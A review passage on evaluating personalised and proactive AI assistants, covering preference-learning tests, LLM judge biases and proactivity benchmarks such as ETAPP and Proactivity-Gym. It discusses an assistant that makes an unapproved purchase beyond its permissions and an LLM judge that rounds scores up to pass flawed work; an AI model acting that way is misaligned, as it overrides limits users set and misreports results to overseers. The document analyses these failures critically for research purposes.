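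Three graduate students checked which preferences were relevant to 20 of the tasks, and their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.463). The paper reports 61.5% accuracy against their majority vote. Its appendix describes this as the students' average accuracy, but that is impossible. When three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't fall below 67%. The figure is presumably the accuracy of the language model that chose the preferences. The model had chosen half the options shown to the students, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

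These doubts affect PrefDisco's main finding. PrefDisco compared generic answers with answers that models gave after being told to ask about the user's preferences. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark, the answers given after asking fitted the user worse, on average, than the generic ones. The models may have learned too little, since they asked only about 1.5 questions each although they had up to five turns. It is hard to say how much a real user would have minded when the score depends on details like herb beds.

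### Cancelling the judge's own taste

In the test by Spohn and colleagues, an assistant can't benefit from appealing to the judge's taste. The judge rates only how strongly an answer shows each of ten narrow style properties, such as persuasiveness. A hidden table, filled in at random, determines which users like which properties, so users who write enthusiastically may prefer persuasive answers in one run of the test and dislike them in the next.

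Suppose the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives every generic answer 0.8 for it. A generic answer then scores +0.8 if the user likes persuasive answers and −0.8 if the user dislikes them. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is zero however biased the judge is. Spohn and colleagues prove that this holds for any assistant that ignores the user's history, including one that only acts as if it knows the user. An assistant can average above zero only by using the history to learn what the user likes.

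Their best method first predicts the user's strongest style preference and then instructs the model to follow it. With Qwen-3.5-27B, users for whom this did better than the unpersonalised model outnumbered those for whom it did worse by 1.79 to 1. The proof guarantees a fair baseline, but a judge that can't recognise persuasive writing will still misjudge the personalised answers. Because the preferences are deliberately arbitrary, the test measures whether an assistant can learn a preference, not whether real people would like the result.

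### Learning the criteria from what the user wrote

Real users seldom list their preferences, so Qiu and colleagues learn the criteria for judging an answer from each user's past writing. They call the method PARL, for preference-aware rubric learning, and test it on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. In each case the assistant has to write as a particular person would, and its answer can be compared with that person's own text.

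A model reads up to ten of the person's recent texts and proposes yes-or-no criteria, each about a single trait. For a film reviewer, one might be "begins with a complaint". The method then checks each criterion against the same texts. At the strictest setting, it discards a criterion if any text fails it. This removes traits specific to a single review, such as a mention of one actor.

The criteria that survive can still be too easy. "Is written in English" would pass every time and reveal nothing about the reviewer. PARL therefore trains the model to write criteria that separate the person's latest real text from five imitations by other methods. For each imitation, it takes the gap between the two scores and computes

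σ(20 × (score of the real text − score of the imitation))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the five values together, and the product determines most of the reward. If the real text and the imitations all score the same, each value is 0.5 and the product is only 0.03. If the real text leads each imitation by 0.1, each value is 0.88 and the product is 0.53.

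When Qiu and colleagues left out this comparison, every Amazon review, real or generic, met the resulting criteria. The table shows how often texts met all of a person's criteria after full training with the version of PARL that also rewards a high score for the real text.

| Task | Person's own text | Generic text | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 27.2% | 90.5% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 21.9% | 77.0% |
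| News headlines | 83.2% | 33.1% | 81.4% |

The learned criteria easily separate a person's writing from generic text, but they barely separate it from a good imitation. The best imitations came from methods PARL had trained against, so imitations from an unfamiliar method might be harder for it to detect.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the same histories to an ordinary judge, Qwen3-235B, and asked it for a score from 1 to 5. It did reasonably well on Amazon reviews. On Reddit, it scored generic posts above the ones the person had written, and on headlines its scores showed no clear pattern. The same model had applied PARL's criteria, so the difficulty was probably in working out which features of a person's history to judge by.

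People's writing is an imperfect guide to what they want to read. Someone who posts curt reviews may still want patient, detailed explanations from an assistant. PARL suits an assistant that drafts text in the user's name, but its results may not apply to one that gives advice or books restaurants.

### Comparing an answer with what the person did

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) compares a model's predictions with what a person actually said or did. The study uses 14 historical autobiographies, including those of Saint Augustine and the nurse Mary Seacole, each split in half. Using information from the first half, a model predicts how the person would respond to a situation described in the second half, without being given the second half itself. Judges compare the prediction with the real passage and score it from 1, for a refusal or an answer that misses entirely, to 5, for an answer that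 gives the specific outcome.

Gulaya tested seven judges on answers whose correct scores were known, five before the main scoring and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, three days after it. Six judges gave the real passage, copied word for word, a score of 5.0, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15. It averaged only 1.20 for correct answers with padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked padding down, to 3.80, and both Gemini models scored actual predictions about a point higher than the other judges did. Gulaya left both Gemini models out of the main panel of three Claude models and two GPT models. This was somewhat inconsistent, since GPT-4o stayed on the panel despite giving padded answers 3.35, a lower score than Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them.

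The five judges largely agreed about which answers were better, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 for every pair of judges. They agreed less on the scores themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.659, just under the customary minimum of 0.667. Including the two Gemini models lowered it to 0.535. The panel is therefore better suited to comparing two systems than to measuring how well either one's answers suit the person.

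Gulaya's audit of the scoring criteria found two problems. The lowest score covers both honest refusals and wildly wrong answers, but judges sometimes gave refusals a 2 or 3, especially if they recited related facts. Longer answers also scored higher when the model had no information about the person (a correlation of 0.60), but not when it had some. Gulaya argues that both problems inflate the uninformed model's scores, so information about the person probably helps more than the reported results show.

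The study also includes a version of the two-user test. Gulaya's software condenses the first half of each book into a description of how the person tends to reason. Compared with no information, the right person's description raised scores by 0.35 points, and a randomly chosen other person's raised them by 0.15. A description chosen to be as unlike the person as possible lowered them by 0.25. Some of the benefit evidently comes from having any description, and without the randomly chosen one for comparison, that part would have been mistaken for the effect of knowing the individual.

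No human raters checked the scores, and the test evaluates Gulaya's own software. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the main predictions and was also on the panel that scored them. The test rewards predicting what people did, which may differ from what they would want from an assistant. For example, a man whose memoir shows him avoiding every quarrel might want help facing the next one.

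## What it means to be proactive

A proactive assistant does more than the user asks, but researchers apply the word to very different behaviours. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people use it even for simple reminders and recommendation systems. According to *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), roboticists use it for timing an action well, starting a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions and acting on a predicted need. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) applies it to a chatbot that refuses a harmful request and then suggests a safe alternative. A proactivity score therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour the test measured.

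### Five behaviours with one name

An assistant can be proactive by adding something useful to a task the user requested. When a user wants food recommendations, for example, the assistant might check recent health and workout records that the user never mentioned. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ETAPP, a benchmark with a separate score for such extras.

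A proactive assistant can also meet a requirement that the user left unstated. Someone who asks for a client update may expect the file format and naming convention they settled on weeks ago. *π-Bench* (2026) tests whether the assistant applies such conventions, or asks about them, before the user has to spell them out.

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, ATRBench, around questions whose answers become useful only later. In their example, a user avoids crowded or loud events but has never said so. An assistant that asked about this during an earlier task can decline an invitation to a crowded event while the user is offline, but one that never asked accepts it.

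An assistant can speak up when the user hasn't asked for anything. For example, it might notice an upcoming trip in the calendar, check which supplies are missing and send a reminder. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and ProactiveBench (Lu and colleagues, 2024) both test this kind of help. The similarly named ProactBench (2026) tests useful additions to a conversation.

Finally, an assistant can work while the user is away. Suppose a researcher spends the day coding and leaves a paper unfinished. The assistant reads the draft, notices that it lacks an evaluation with human participants, prepares the materials for one overnight and presents them in the morning. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents Proactivity-Gym, a simulation that covers this kind of work over several days. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProActEval,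 which tests preparation between messages. For instance, after scheduling a project review, an assistant could gather progress updates and known risks before the user asks for them.

In π-Bench, an assistant can show initiative within the user's request, so one that never speaks first could still score full marks. The same assistant could miss every need in HALO.

### A definition and five dimensions

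Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour intended to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". Their examples show that this includes going beyond what the user asked for, as well as acting when the user has asked for nothing. In one, the user asks the assistant to fix a parsing error, and it also repairs a separate defect in the same software that the user had not asked it to fix.

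*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity relative to the user's instruction. To be proactive, an assistant must introduce something the instruction didn't settle, such as a new goal, a moment to act or a question. It must have a real alternative and choose based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences. The action must also serve a benefit the user would endorse. Deciding how to word a requested answer doesn't count.

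A timer also fails this test because, although it starts the interaction, the user has already chosen the time and the message. Much of what OpenClaw does may fail for the same reason. Hu and colleagues, who built ProActEval, describe OpenClaw's scheduled checks as largely following routines that users set up.

Oh and colleagues describe proactive help along five dimensions:

- **Task scope** is whether the help serves the current task or a separate one.
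- **Anticipation horizon** is when the user will need it: immediately, later in the same active period, or after that period ends.
- **Activation trigger** is what starts the search for useful work. It can be a user's request, an outside event such as a calendar alert, or the assistant's own review.
- **Processing timing** is when the work happens. Interaction time covers the user's active periods, including brief pauses. Sleep time covers the inactive periods between them, when background work doesn't compete with the user's tasks for computing power.
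- **Intervention depth** is how far the assistant goes. It can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or execute an action without further confirmation.

The table places one example of each behaviour along these dimensions. The overnight example comes from Oh and colleagues, and the other placements follow from their definitions.

| Behaviour | Scope | Horizon | Trigger | Timing | Depth |
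|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to a request (health records) | Current task | Immediate | User's request | Interaction time | Suggest |
| Meeting an unstated requirement (file format) | Current task | Immediate | User's request | Interaction time | Execute |
| Asking for later (crowded events) | Separate task | After this period | User's request | Interaction time | No clear place |
| Speaking up unasked (trip supplies) | Separate task | After this period | Outside event | Interaction time | Suggest |
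| Working while the user is away (unfinished paper) | Separate task | After this period | Assistant's own review | Sleep time | Prepare, then suggest |

Horizon and timing can vary independently. The assistant could have prepared the evaluation materials during the day if there had been spare computing power, and the researcher still wouldn't have looked at them until morning.

Depth is the least settled dimension. A question to the user has no clear place on the scale, because the user can see it, unlike preparation, but it gives them nothing to review. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the assistant stay silent, ask, assist or act. Researchers also order the levels differently. Pei and colleagues rank them by how much work the assistant does, so a reminder falls below preparation. Oh and colleagues rank them by how much the assistant shows the user, so a suggestion falls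 above preparation.

### Five hard cases

Researchers disagree about whether a clarifying question is proactive. In π-Bench, a question that targets a missing requirement earns as much credit as meeting the requirement without asking. Oh and colleagues exclude the clarification of ambiguous requests from their scope. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) traces the disagreement to two lines of research. One treats proactivity as suggesting useful tasks, and the other as asking before acting on an uncertain request.

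Tang and colleagues offer a way to decide. They count a question as proactive if the assistant chose to ask it and the answer changes what it does next. Ignoring side effects such as politeness, the question is worth

(expected value with the answer) − (value without it) − (cost of asking)

One VitaBench 2.0 user's coffee order depends on whether his meeting is in the morning or the afternoon. If both are equally likely, and the right coffee is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a guess is worth 0.5 on average and an order placed after asking is worth 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the inconvenience to him is less than 0.5 on the same scale. If he drank the same coffee all day, the answer couldn't change the order and the question would only waste his time. The question about crowded events is also worthwhile, as long as the calculation includes later tasks.

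Correct but obvious tips can be hard to rule out. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the hatchback after work tomorrow. "Drive safe" is friendly but adds nothing. A better reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. To pass, a reply at this stage must use a specific detail from the conversation to offer something new. A model sorted 1,079 failed replies from eight assistants, classifying 44% as generic closings and 45% as repeating work already delivered.

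This rule excludes empty tips but not all obvious ones. For example, "Put the heavy boxes at the bottom" also builds on the detail about the hatchback, but most adults already know it. Whether a tip is obvious depends on what the user knows, and a judge that sees only the conversation has to guess.

Under Oh and colleagues' definition, a warning about something the user already knows can still be proactive, because the definition depends on the behaviour's purpose, not its result. If the user has already rebooked a delayed flight, a warning about the delay is proactive but useless. Proactivity-Gym includes cases like this, in which the user has dealt with a problem or an opportunity has passed, and the right response is to do nothing. But people forget things they know, and a parent who knows about Tuesday's swimming lesson may still be glad of a reminder. Since knowledge alone doesn't make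 a reminder pointless, a test needs to specify what the user has already done.

A purchase the user didn't ask for can turn out to be welcome and still have been a bad decision. In one Proactivity-Gym scenario, a user, Jordan, asks whether a monitor really costs £150, and the assistant has to work out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. Oh and colleagues wrote three versions of Jordan with different rules about what the assistant may do without approval. The first requires approval even to save a purchase plan to a connected app, the second lets the assistant save the plan but not buy anything, and the third also permits the £160 purchase. An assistant that buys the monitor and cable for all three chooses the right products each time but exceeds its permissions in the first two cases.

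Even if the strictest version of Jordan were delighted with the purchase, Tang and colleagues would reject it, because they treat permission as a fixed limit that no benefit can outweigh. They also don't count ordinary acceptance as consent. Oh and colleagues' human study supports this caution, since participants' trust fell when an assistant skipped a required approval, even though the outcome was correct. The purchase is proactive and useful, but it is still an overreach, and a test that scored only the outcome would reward the assistant for risking it without permission.

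Tang and colleagues require that an assistant deciding whether to intervene always have the option to stay silent. Staying silent now leaves open the chance to help later. Suppose a reminder has a value of 5 to the user at any time today, but interrupting them reduces that value by 3 during a meeting and by only 1 in the evening. Speaking during the meeting then has a net value of 2, while waiting until the evening has a net value of 4, so the assistant can be right that the user needs help and still be right to wait.

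Silence is hard to score because an assistant that held back for a good reason and one that noticed nothing may give the same empty reply. A test can tell them apart by using similar situations, only some of which call for help. HALO does something like this by stopping the same series of events at different points, some of them too early for help. An assistant that is always silent will pass at the early points and fail at the later ones.

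### Completeness, verbosity and autonomy

Completeness is whether the finished work meets every requirement, however the assistant learned of them. In π-Bench, the simulated user eventually supplies any requirement the assistant has neither worked out nor asked about, so a passive assistant can still meet them all. An assistant can also anticipate every requirement and then get the figures wrong. π-Bench therefore has separate scores for proactivity and completeness.

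Verbosity is easy to mistake for proactivity because a longer answer has room for more extras. The hatchback tip takes only a sentence or two, while a page of general packing advice might contain nothing the user needs. Judges may not notice the difference. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that GPT-4, as a judge, tended to favour longer answers when quality was comparable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested four models by showing them an answer and a padded version of it. Three preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all four chose the longer, complete one between 88% and 100% of the time. The three models therefore seem to favour padding even though they can recognise completeness.

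More initiative isn't always better. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) draws on research into workplace behaviour, which describes effective proactivity as stepping outside one's role to a well-judged extent. An employee who keeps taking on other people's jobs shows a lot of initiative but may disrupt everyone's work.

Bui and Evangelopoulos use "proactivity" to mean deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. It differs from autonomy, which is acting without supervision. An assistant that books an entire holiday on request, without checking back, is highly autonomous but need not be proactive. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an assistant that is proactive but has limited autonomy. The assistant, which has permission to listen, hears a colleague ask the user to send a revised report by Friday. Without being asked, it notes the deadline, drafts the message and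 waits for a natural break to check with the user. It doesn't send the report, because its rules forbid sending messages without confirmation.

Products can become more autonomous without being able to judge when to interrupt a user and when to stay silent. Bui and Evangelopoulos examined public information about five deployed coding agents, several of which can start work on a schedule or after an outside event. They found no evidence that any of the five weighed how disruptive an interruption would be for the developer, or treated staying silent as an explicit choice.

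### Why proactivity depends on the person

Oh and colleagues describe an assistant that offers a recap of the last meeting ten minutes before the next one. Someone who has spent the morning debugging code might welcome it, while the person who wrote the meeting notes might find it irritating. In a user study of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant for daily life, participants differed in how much they valued unrequested help. They did, however, share a preference for concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, over being asked whether they needed help, which often felt like an unnecessary interruption.

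Zargham and colleagues report that users typically want little initiative at first and accept more as they become familiar with a system. Harfi and colleagues don't recommend training every model towards a high ProactBench score, because norms about unsolicited advice differ between languages and cultures.

An assistant can personalise without being proactive, or the reverse. If a user asks for a restaurant and the assistant picks one that suits their Mediterranean diet, it is personalising. If it adds that the kitchen closes at nine, it is being proactive, but the information would help almost any diner. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about memory. An assistant may need no long-term memory to warn of an immediate hazard, and one that searches years of records only when instructed is still reactive.

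The boundary between personalisation and proactivity is less clear when the assistant uses personal records to fill a gap in a request. The woman in VitaBench 2.0 who ordered dessert didn't mention that she loves durian, and Chen and colleagues count using that fact as personalisation. A file format settled in an earlier session is also an unstated preference, but π-Bench counts using it as proactivity. In ETAPP's food example, checking the user's health records is proactive because the user didn't ask for it, but its purpose is to personalise the recommendation.

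An evaluation can score personalisation and proactivity separately by keeping the need the same and changing the user. All three versions of Jordan need the same monitor and cable, so one score can measure whether the assistant worked that out, and another whether it went as far as that version of Jordan allows and no further. An assistant that always buys would do well on the first score and badly on the second. ETAPP uses a simpler method, in which one judge gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for personalisation and proactivity. The people who write ETAPP's key points must then decide which score the health records should affect.

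## Why judges misjudge proactive service, and what key points change

Hao and colleagues compared the scores of ETAPP's judge with those of human raters, once with key points and once without. With key points, the judge's average error almost disappeared, but its scores for individual answers were still imprecise.

### The test and its three scores

ETAPP pairs each of 50 instructions with each of 16 invented users, making 800 test cases. The assistant works in a sandbox with 33 tools (functional APIs). *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the areas they cover: scheduling, email, health, music, navigation, shopping, smart-home devices, weather and web browsing. Each user's profile contains demographic details, general preferences and habits tied to particular tools.

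One user is a 28-year-old social media blogger in Los Angeles who likes stylish products and vegan-friendly brands. She asks the assistant to look at her shopping cart and recommend cheaper alternatives. The cart comes to $374.95 and includes a smart speaker at $129.99. When Zhang and colleagues ran this case, GPT-4o suggested something cheaper for each item. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that it hadn't seen the cart and asked her what was in it.

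The judge reads the request, the profile and the record of the assistant's work, then scores the work from 0 to 5 on procedure, personalisation and proactivity, with an explanation. Procedure covers whether the assistant completed the task, used its tools accurately, avoided needless steps and summed up clearly. Claude's answer would do badly here because Claude never opened the cart. Personalisation covers how well the work reflects the user's profile, so leather shoes would be a poor suggestion for the blogger. Proactivity covers useful help beyond the request. Zhang and colleagues also report a combined score, the sum of the three divided by 15.

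The criteria for proactivity reward an assistant that anticipates needs the user hasn't mentioned or proposes helpful actions, for example by pointing out a risk or offering a useful alternative. The blogger asked for alternatives, so the judge has to decide what her request covers before it can give the assistant credit for going beyond it.

The judge must then decide which extras the user would value. An assistant could offer to swap the items in the cart, look for a sale next week or question whether she needs a smart speaker. She might welcome the first and find the last impertinent. The judge can't settle this from general criteria, which also give it little help when an assistant is right to add nothing.

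### Why the judge was too generous

When the judge had only the criteria, it scored assistants too high. Hao and colleagues suggest that it lacks knowledge of what personalised and proactive service looks like, but this is their conjecture, and the high scores could have other explanations.

Judges may overrate any answer they see on its own, because they have no better answer to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that two judge models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison with another answer. If this happened in ETAPP, the judge's overrating is not specific to proactivity.

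This generosity could also be a trait of the model that Hao and colleagues used as the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark the same 977 essays by Brazilian students on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on average, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). Switching versions of a model moved the average by up to 133 points. A different judge might therefore have been less generous than ETAPP's, or even too strict.

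A third possibility is that the criteria didn't require the judge to look for omissions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using security reports on invented cloud-computing systems. Each system had two planted weaknesses, and some reports missed one. When the judges gave a verdict without a checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that missed a weakness, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With six hand-written checks for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

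Sonnet could evidently recognise the omission once it had a reason to look for it. Missing proactive help is also an omission. An answer that recommends cheaper speakers without warning about a return deadline can read well, and nothing in it draws attention to the missing warning. ETAPP's judge may therefore have been able to recognise such a warning as good service but still not have checked for one while scoring.

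Of these explanations, this one best fits the improvement from key points, which give the judge a list of what to look for. But the improvement is equally consistent with Hao and colleagues' conjecture, since key points would also help a judge that lacked knowledge of what a proactive answer should contain. To separate the two, a researcher could ask the judge to list what such an answer should contain before showing it any answers. If its list matched one written by people, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation for the generous scores.

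Asgari and colleagues conclude that the checklist matters far more than the model applying it, which seems to conflict with Sunkavalli's results. The scoring format probably explains much of the difference. Asgari and colleagues' three judges, all Claude models, agreed within a few points when they answered specific yes-or-no questions. When the same judges used a general 1-to-5 scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%. Sunkavalli's judges also marked on scales, as does ETAPP's judge, even when it has key points.

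### How key points work

The annotators write the key points for an instruction before testing, and the judge receives this list along with the criteria and the assistant's work.

In an example about music, the judge scores the assistant on three proactivity points, each worth up to 2. The assistant earns 2 for the one it meets in full and 0 for the other two, which require further suggestions it didn't make. The judge then gives the assistant 2 out of 5 for proactivity.

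ETAPP has no formula for turning the points into a final score, so the judge has to decide it. The assistant earned 2 of the 6 available points. Scaling that proportionally gives 5 × 2/6 = 1.67, which rounds to 2. Adding the points also gives 2, but that can't be the general rule because an assistant that met all three key points would score 6 on a scale that ends at 5.

That last step can undo careful work on the points. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a judge that audited research packages containing planted flaws. In 22 of 23 cases of one kind, it correctly flagged the flaw as critical but didn't lower the relevant score as far as the criteria required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The paper recommends that the model only report findings and that a program compute the verdict from them. ETAPP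 could do this with a fixed formula, but the formula would need a weight for each point.

Specific points make judges more consistent with each other. When *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced general scores with a fixed list of five to eight criteria for each question, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The paper leaves comparison with human experts to later work, so this increase shows only that the judges were applying the same standard, which could still be wrong.

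### Would the user want the suggestions?

In the music example, the assistant gets full marks only if it makes both missing suggestions. Under a proportional rule, making one of them would raise its score from 1.67 to 3.33. The extra suggestions may or may not help the user. Someone planning a party may be glad of more ideas, but someone who is cooking or trying to fall asleep probably wants the music to start without more talk, and might give the original answer a 5.

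Key points let a judge check whether the assistant made a particular suggestion, instead of deciding whether this user would have welcomed more help. The check is easier, and a judge can do it quite reliably. The annotator made the harder decision by putting the suggestion on the list. If the annotator was wrong about what the user wanted, the judge will be wrong too, even if it applies the list perfectly.

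A list of checks can stray far from the task, as an experiment by Asgari and colleagues shows. They also had a model write checks for the security reports, and with 12 of these for each system, the judge passed only 4% of the correct reports. Nearly all the checks that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

In that task, the unrequested advice was optional, so the checks were wrong. Proactivity is harder to judge because unrequested help is what the judge is supposed to score. An annotator can't remove a point from the list just because the user didn't ask for it, and can't tell from the instruction alone which extras a user would appreciate.

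Users' verdicts could help, even without written criteria or explanations. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 36 reports, each labelled only pass or fail, along with the judge's answers to every check. From these, the model learned that recommendations were optional. Real users of an assistant could supply similar labels by saying whether they were satisfied with an answer.

The same labels can show which key points make the list less accurate. Suppose a user is happy with an answer that fails two points on the list. Asgari and colleagues' method gives each point half the blame for the wrong verdict. If the user is unhappy with another answer that fails four points, each point gets a quarter of the credit for the correct verdict. In general, when an answer fails *n* points, each gets a share of 1/*n*. This equal share is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a result among the factors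 that contributed to it. Adding up the shares over many answers identifies points that are often failed by answers users like but seldom by answers they dislike. The calculation assumes that an answer must meet every point to pass, so it would need to be modified for ETAPP's 0-to-5 scores.

Asking a model to revise the list can't replace these labels. When models reviewed a set of hand-written checks without the labels, they added requirements such as security advice, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. They also deleted useful checks. Of 186 deletions, 78 removed the only check that had caught a flawed report, while just 2 removed a check that had helped to fail a correct one.

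### What the check against human raters found

Hao and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 96 cases. With key points, the mean difference was 0.01 points, so the judge's scores were neither too high nor too low overall. The Bland-Altman limits of agreement were about ±1.9 points, compared with ±2.24 without key points. The judge's score was within one point of the human score 89.6% of the time.

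A mean difference near zero and limits of almost two points may seem contradictory, but positive and negative errors cancel in the mean. Take 20 answers:

| Judge minus human | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| +2 | 1 |
| +1 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 |
| −1 | 5 |
| −2 | 1 |

The mean difference is exactly 0, and 18 of the 20 scores, or 90%, are within one point. But the standard deviation of the differences is 0.97, which gives limits of ±1.96 × 0.97, or ±1.9. These invented figures are close to those Hao and colleagues found.

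The judge is therefore much better at scoring an assistant over many cases than at scoring one answer. If it gives an answer 3, a human might easily have given 2 or 4, and occasionally 1 or 5. If the errors were independent, the standard error of an assistant's average over 800 cases would be 0.97/√800, or about 0.03 points. But the errors are probably related, because a badly chosen key point can distort the scores for all 16 users who receive that instruction. If the 16 errors for each instruction were identical, there would be only 50 independent errors, and the standard error would be 0.97/√50, or about 0.14.

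The bias estimate of 0.01 also has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points in either direction, based on 96 cases and a standard deviation near 0.97. That still rules out a large average bias on cases like these.

Like any raw percentage of agreement, the 89.6% figure may make the judge look better than it is. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of the human score whenever that score was 2, 3 or 4.

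Removing the average bias may be the less impressive part of the result, because there are easier ways to do it. Sunkavalli compared judges' marks with human marks on a sample of essays and corrected each judge for its typical error. This reduced a false 133-point drop between two model versions to almost nothing, and 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the removable error. The correction didn't fix disagreements about particular essays. If ETAPP's judge had simply been too generous by a constant amount, Hao and colleagues could have subtracted that amount instead of writing key points.

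The better measure of what key points contribute is how far they narrowed the limits, because subtracting a constant from every score would not narrow them. Key points narrowed the limits from ±2.24 to ±1.9, a modest improvement. Scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores might narrow them a little further. However, Sunkavalli found that repetition makes a judge's scores more stable but not as accurate as a trained human's, because the judge repeats the same misreadings.

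Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human raters, who can also be inconsistent and, like the judge, did not know the users.

### Whose points are they?

Two graduate students wrote and verified ETAPP's key points. A group this small can catch slips and unclear wording, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that both students share. If both like an assistant that offers several follow-up ideas, assistants that do so will score higher, even for users who find this tiresome.

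The key points also stay the same for all 16 users who receive an instruction, although the paper's abstract describes them as written for each test case. To apply to all 16, a point has to be fairly general. "Suggest vegan shoes" would suit the blogger but not most other users. "Take the user's lifestyle into account" would suit everyone, but the judge would then have to work out from the profile what that means, and key points were meant to reduce that kind of open-ended judgement.

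Using the same key points for every user is just as much a problem for proactivity. If a point requires further music suggestions, an assistant has to make them to every user to get full marks, including users whose profiles suggest that they prefer short answers. It gets no credit for learning that one user likes suggestions and another doesn't. ETAPP is well structured to test this, because it gives the same instruction to 16 people, but at least some of the points would need to differ between them.

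Another limitation of a list of things to do is that it has no natural way to credit a helpful extra that the students didn't foresee, or a decision to leave something out. Asgari and colleagues dealt with unforeseen omissions in their security reports by adding an open check for every other real weakness in the system. That check caught all the omissions that the list's author hadn't anticipated, but the judge could consult a full inventory of the system. No comparable inventory exists of everything a person would have liked.

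Key points also made one of the three scores worse. The judge agreed less well with the human raters on procedure when it had them. One possible cause is a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. ETAPP's judge returns all three scores together, so an assistant that misses several proactivity points may seem less competent generally and lose marks for procedure as well. (Judges can also mistake competence for trustworthiness, which may be a related fault.)

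If halo is the cause, the obvious remedy is to score procedure in a separate request that omits the key points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. When Sunkavalli scored each aspect of an essay in a separate request, the halo effect fell by half. But essays are very different from shopping and calendar tasks, and the extra text may have distracted ETAPP's judge in some other way.

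### When the assistant writes its own points

Hao and colleagues also prompted the assistant to write its own key points before acting. They call this E-ReAct, a variant of the common ReAct method, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. For the shopping cart, the assistant might note that it should respect the blogger's taste for vegan-friendly products and check whether any replacement will arrive late.

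With E-ReAct, the assistant has to work out the key points itself from the request and the profile, rather than being given the students' list. (*ProactBench* goes further and tests what happens when the assistant sees the scoring criteria.) The E-ReAct prompt relies on a language model being able to say what personalised and proactive service would involve, which is the knowledge Hao and colleagues suspect the judge lacks. The assumption behind the prompt and their suspicion could both be right if a model has the knowledge but uses it only when told to spell it out, or if assistants and judges run on models of different ability.

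Planning under E-ReAct may raise an assistant's score by making it more considerate, by making its answers look more like a list of extras, which a judge working through a list would reward, or both. Having the user rate answers produced with and without the prompt would show which effect matters more.

### Machine-written points in ETAPP-Hard

Writing key points by hand is slow, and in May 2026 Zhang and colleagues had a language model write them instead. Their harder version of the benchmark, ETAPP-Hard, has 200 new instructions. For each instruction, they chose a user, a time, a place and three to five kinds of tool. They showed the model the user's profile and some of the user's records, and told it to write a natural request with three to five key points for personalisation and three to six for proactivity.

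The procedure then gives each instruction to all 16 users, which makes 3,200 cases. But the key points come from the profile and records of the one user for whom the model wrote the instruction. The students at least wrote their points for an instruction that anyone might give. A machine-written point could depend on the original user's diet or calendar, and the judge would still apply it to the 15 other users.

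The prompt also instructs the model to name specific tools in every key point. This makes the points easy to check, because the judge can see whether the assistant used the tool. But it favours assistants that do more, even though the most useful addition is sometimes one sentence of advice or nothing at all.

Zhang and colleagues used ETAPP to test models and also to train them, with the judge's scores as part of the reward. The table shows some of the proactivity scores, which are now of historical interest because newer models have replaced the commercial ones listed.

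| Model | ETAPP | ETAPP-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.19 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 4.09 | 3.78 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored higher for proactivity on the version meant to be harder, although their scores for personalisation and procedure fell. Complicated requests may offer more openings for extra help. Or a machine-written list of key points may contain suggestions that large models tend to make anyway. Scoring the same answers against both human-written and machine-written points would show whether the scores depend on who wrote the points.

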